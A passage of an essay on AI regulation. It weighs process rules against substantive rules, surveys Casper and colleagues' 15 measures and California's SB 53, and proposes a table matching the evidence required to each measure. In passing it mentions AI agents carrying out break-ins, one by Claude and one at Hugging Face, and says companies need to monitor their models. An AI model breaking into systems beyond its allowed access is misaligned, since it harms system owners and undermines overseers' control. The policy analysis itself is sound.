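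They also compare calls for evidence-based AI policy with the tobacco industry's old requests for more research. Their examples are a 2024 letter from Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress and 1965 testimony from a doctor who opposed action on smoking without "reasonably positive evidence". Similar wording is poor evidence of similar motives, and people have also asked for proof of dangers that turned out not to exist. The complaint about undisclosed interests is stronger. The 2024 article by Bommasani and his co-authors did not list the company ties of five of its seventeen writers, one of whom was Meta's vice president of AI research.

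### Process and substantive regulation

Casper and colleagues distinguish two kinds of regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with their systems, for example by banning the release of a certain kind of model. Process regulation limits how developers work, for example by requiring them to assess risks and report the results. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, while a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule.

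They accept that thin evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive regulation, though not always a decisive one. But they see it as a reason to adopt process regulation, which would produce the missing evidence. They propose 15 measures, including a register of the most advanced models, independent risk assessments, incident reports, protection for whistleblowers and documented shutdown procedures. None of these depends on which risk turns out to be real, so people worried about discrimination and people worried about extinction could support the same law.

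By their count, the United States had fully adopted only one of the 15 measures by February 2025, a government institute to study AI risks. California adopted several more that September, when Governor Newsom signed SB 53, a year after vetoing SB 1047. SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and it protects whistleblowers.

One objection is that this paperwork would burden developers. Casper and colleagues reply that it is far lighter than a ban, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have already publicly committed to the most demanding parts, such as risk assessments. This reply works well for those three companies but less well for a small firm without a compliance department. A law could exempt small firms by applying only to models that cost more than a set amount to train. Newsom had criticised that kind of threshold in SB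 1047 because a cheap model can be dangerous. Casper and colleagues think a crude threshold is tolerable for process rules, since a mistake usually just means that a company does unnecessary paperwork. They say less about the opposite mistake, in which a dangerous model falls below the threshold and nobody has to report on it.

Others fear that reporting rules would lead to overreach, because officials could use the reports to justify heavier regulation or courts could use them to hold companies liable. Casper and colleagues admit that this happens, but answer that further regulation would follow only if the information persuaded people it was needed, and that a democracy should not need protection from such information. This reply is persuasive about legislation, but less reassuring to a company that honestly records a small risk and then has to explain the document to a jury after an accident.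 A legislature could reduce that worry by limiting how courts may use honest reports, though this would make it harder for some victims to win their lawsuits.

Process rules can also restrict more than they seem to. Casper and colleagues include labels on AI-generated content in their list, but Mendez objected that California's labelling condition for satire forced people to speak. A hidden watermark would interfere less with a joke than a visible notice. If a law required an independent assessment before release and no assessor was willing to approve a model, the law would effectively ban it.

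Even a well-designed reporting duty covers only the incidents a company has noticed, and Anthropic took months to notice one of Claude's break-ins. Companies therefore have to monitor their models as well as report incidents, and monitoring is also one of the 15 measures.

### Matching the evidence to the measure

The distinction between process and substantive rules is a rough guide to cost, but costs vary considerably within each group. A graded standard would use each measure's own cost, requiring more evidence as that cost rose and less as the harm became more severe and harder to reverse. This follows from the break-even probability, which rises with *C* and falls with *L*. Irreversible harm makes *L* larger because nobody can repair the damage once it has been documented.

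The table below is one way to set the levels. Legislators could reasonably choose others, provided that they chose them in advance.

| Measure | Evidence required if the harm is limited and repairable | Evidence required if the harm is severe and permanent |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure and incident reports | Demonstrated capability | A specific mechanism that outside experts find credible |
| Compulsory outside tests before release | Recorded case | Demonstrated capability |
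| Ban on a particular use or product | Measured prevalence | Recorded case, which may be a precursor |
| Halt to training more powerful models | Measured effect | Several recorded precursors, and good evidence that cheaper measures would fail |

A ban on publishing sexual deepfakes would have been justified in the summer of 2018, because there were recorded cases and a victim cannot take back a video once strangers have copied it. A criminal law on election deepfakes would not have been justified in 2019, because there was no clear recorded case, although a disclosure rule could have been.

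Every level in the table requires some evidence, even for the worst harms. Without that minimum, anyone could justify a halt to AI development by imagining a bad enough outcome. An expiry date can limit the harm from acting too early, because a mistaken restriction then ends unless legislators renew it. California's 2019 election law was due to lapse in 2023, and the legislature extended it to 2027. Legislators may renew a law out of habit, so they should also say what evidence would persuade them to drop it.

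Defenders of the documented-harm rule would welcome requiring a measured effect before a halt, but the strict ones would reject every restriction based on a mechanism or a demonstrated capability. They could also object that campaigners will call any harm permanent to lower the standard. This is a real weakness, so legislators would need advice on severity from people with no stake in the restriction. More moderate advocates of evidence, such as Bommasani and his co-authors, could accept most of the scheme, since they already reserve their high standard for "highly committal policy".

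People who think the early forecasts refute the rule would accept acting before harm is on record, but they might find the table too slow for repairable harms. A freelance translator who loses her clients this year gets little from a measure that waits until economists have counted enough people like her. Supporters of the Future of Life Institute's pause letter would have a deeper objection, because the graded standard shifts the burden of proof from developers to governments.

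Those who trust only forecasts based on existing systems, companies and motives would accept early action on deepfakes and fraud. They could also accept reporting rules aimed at catastrophic risks, which resemble the transparency that Bender, Gebru and their co-authors requested in 2023. They would reject a halt based on forecasts of extinction, because they would not lower the standard of evidence for a severe harm when nobody can observe most of the steps that lead to it. They would find it harder to reject compulsory outside tests of advanced agents, because the Hugging Face break-in is a recorded case, carried out by existing agents that a known company built.
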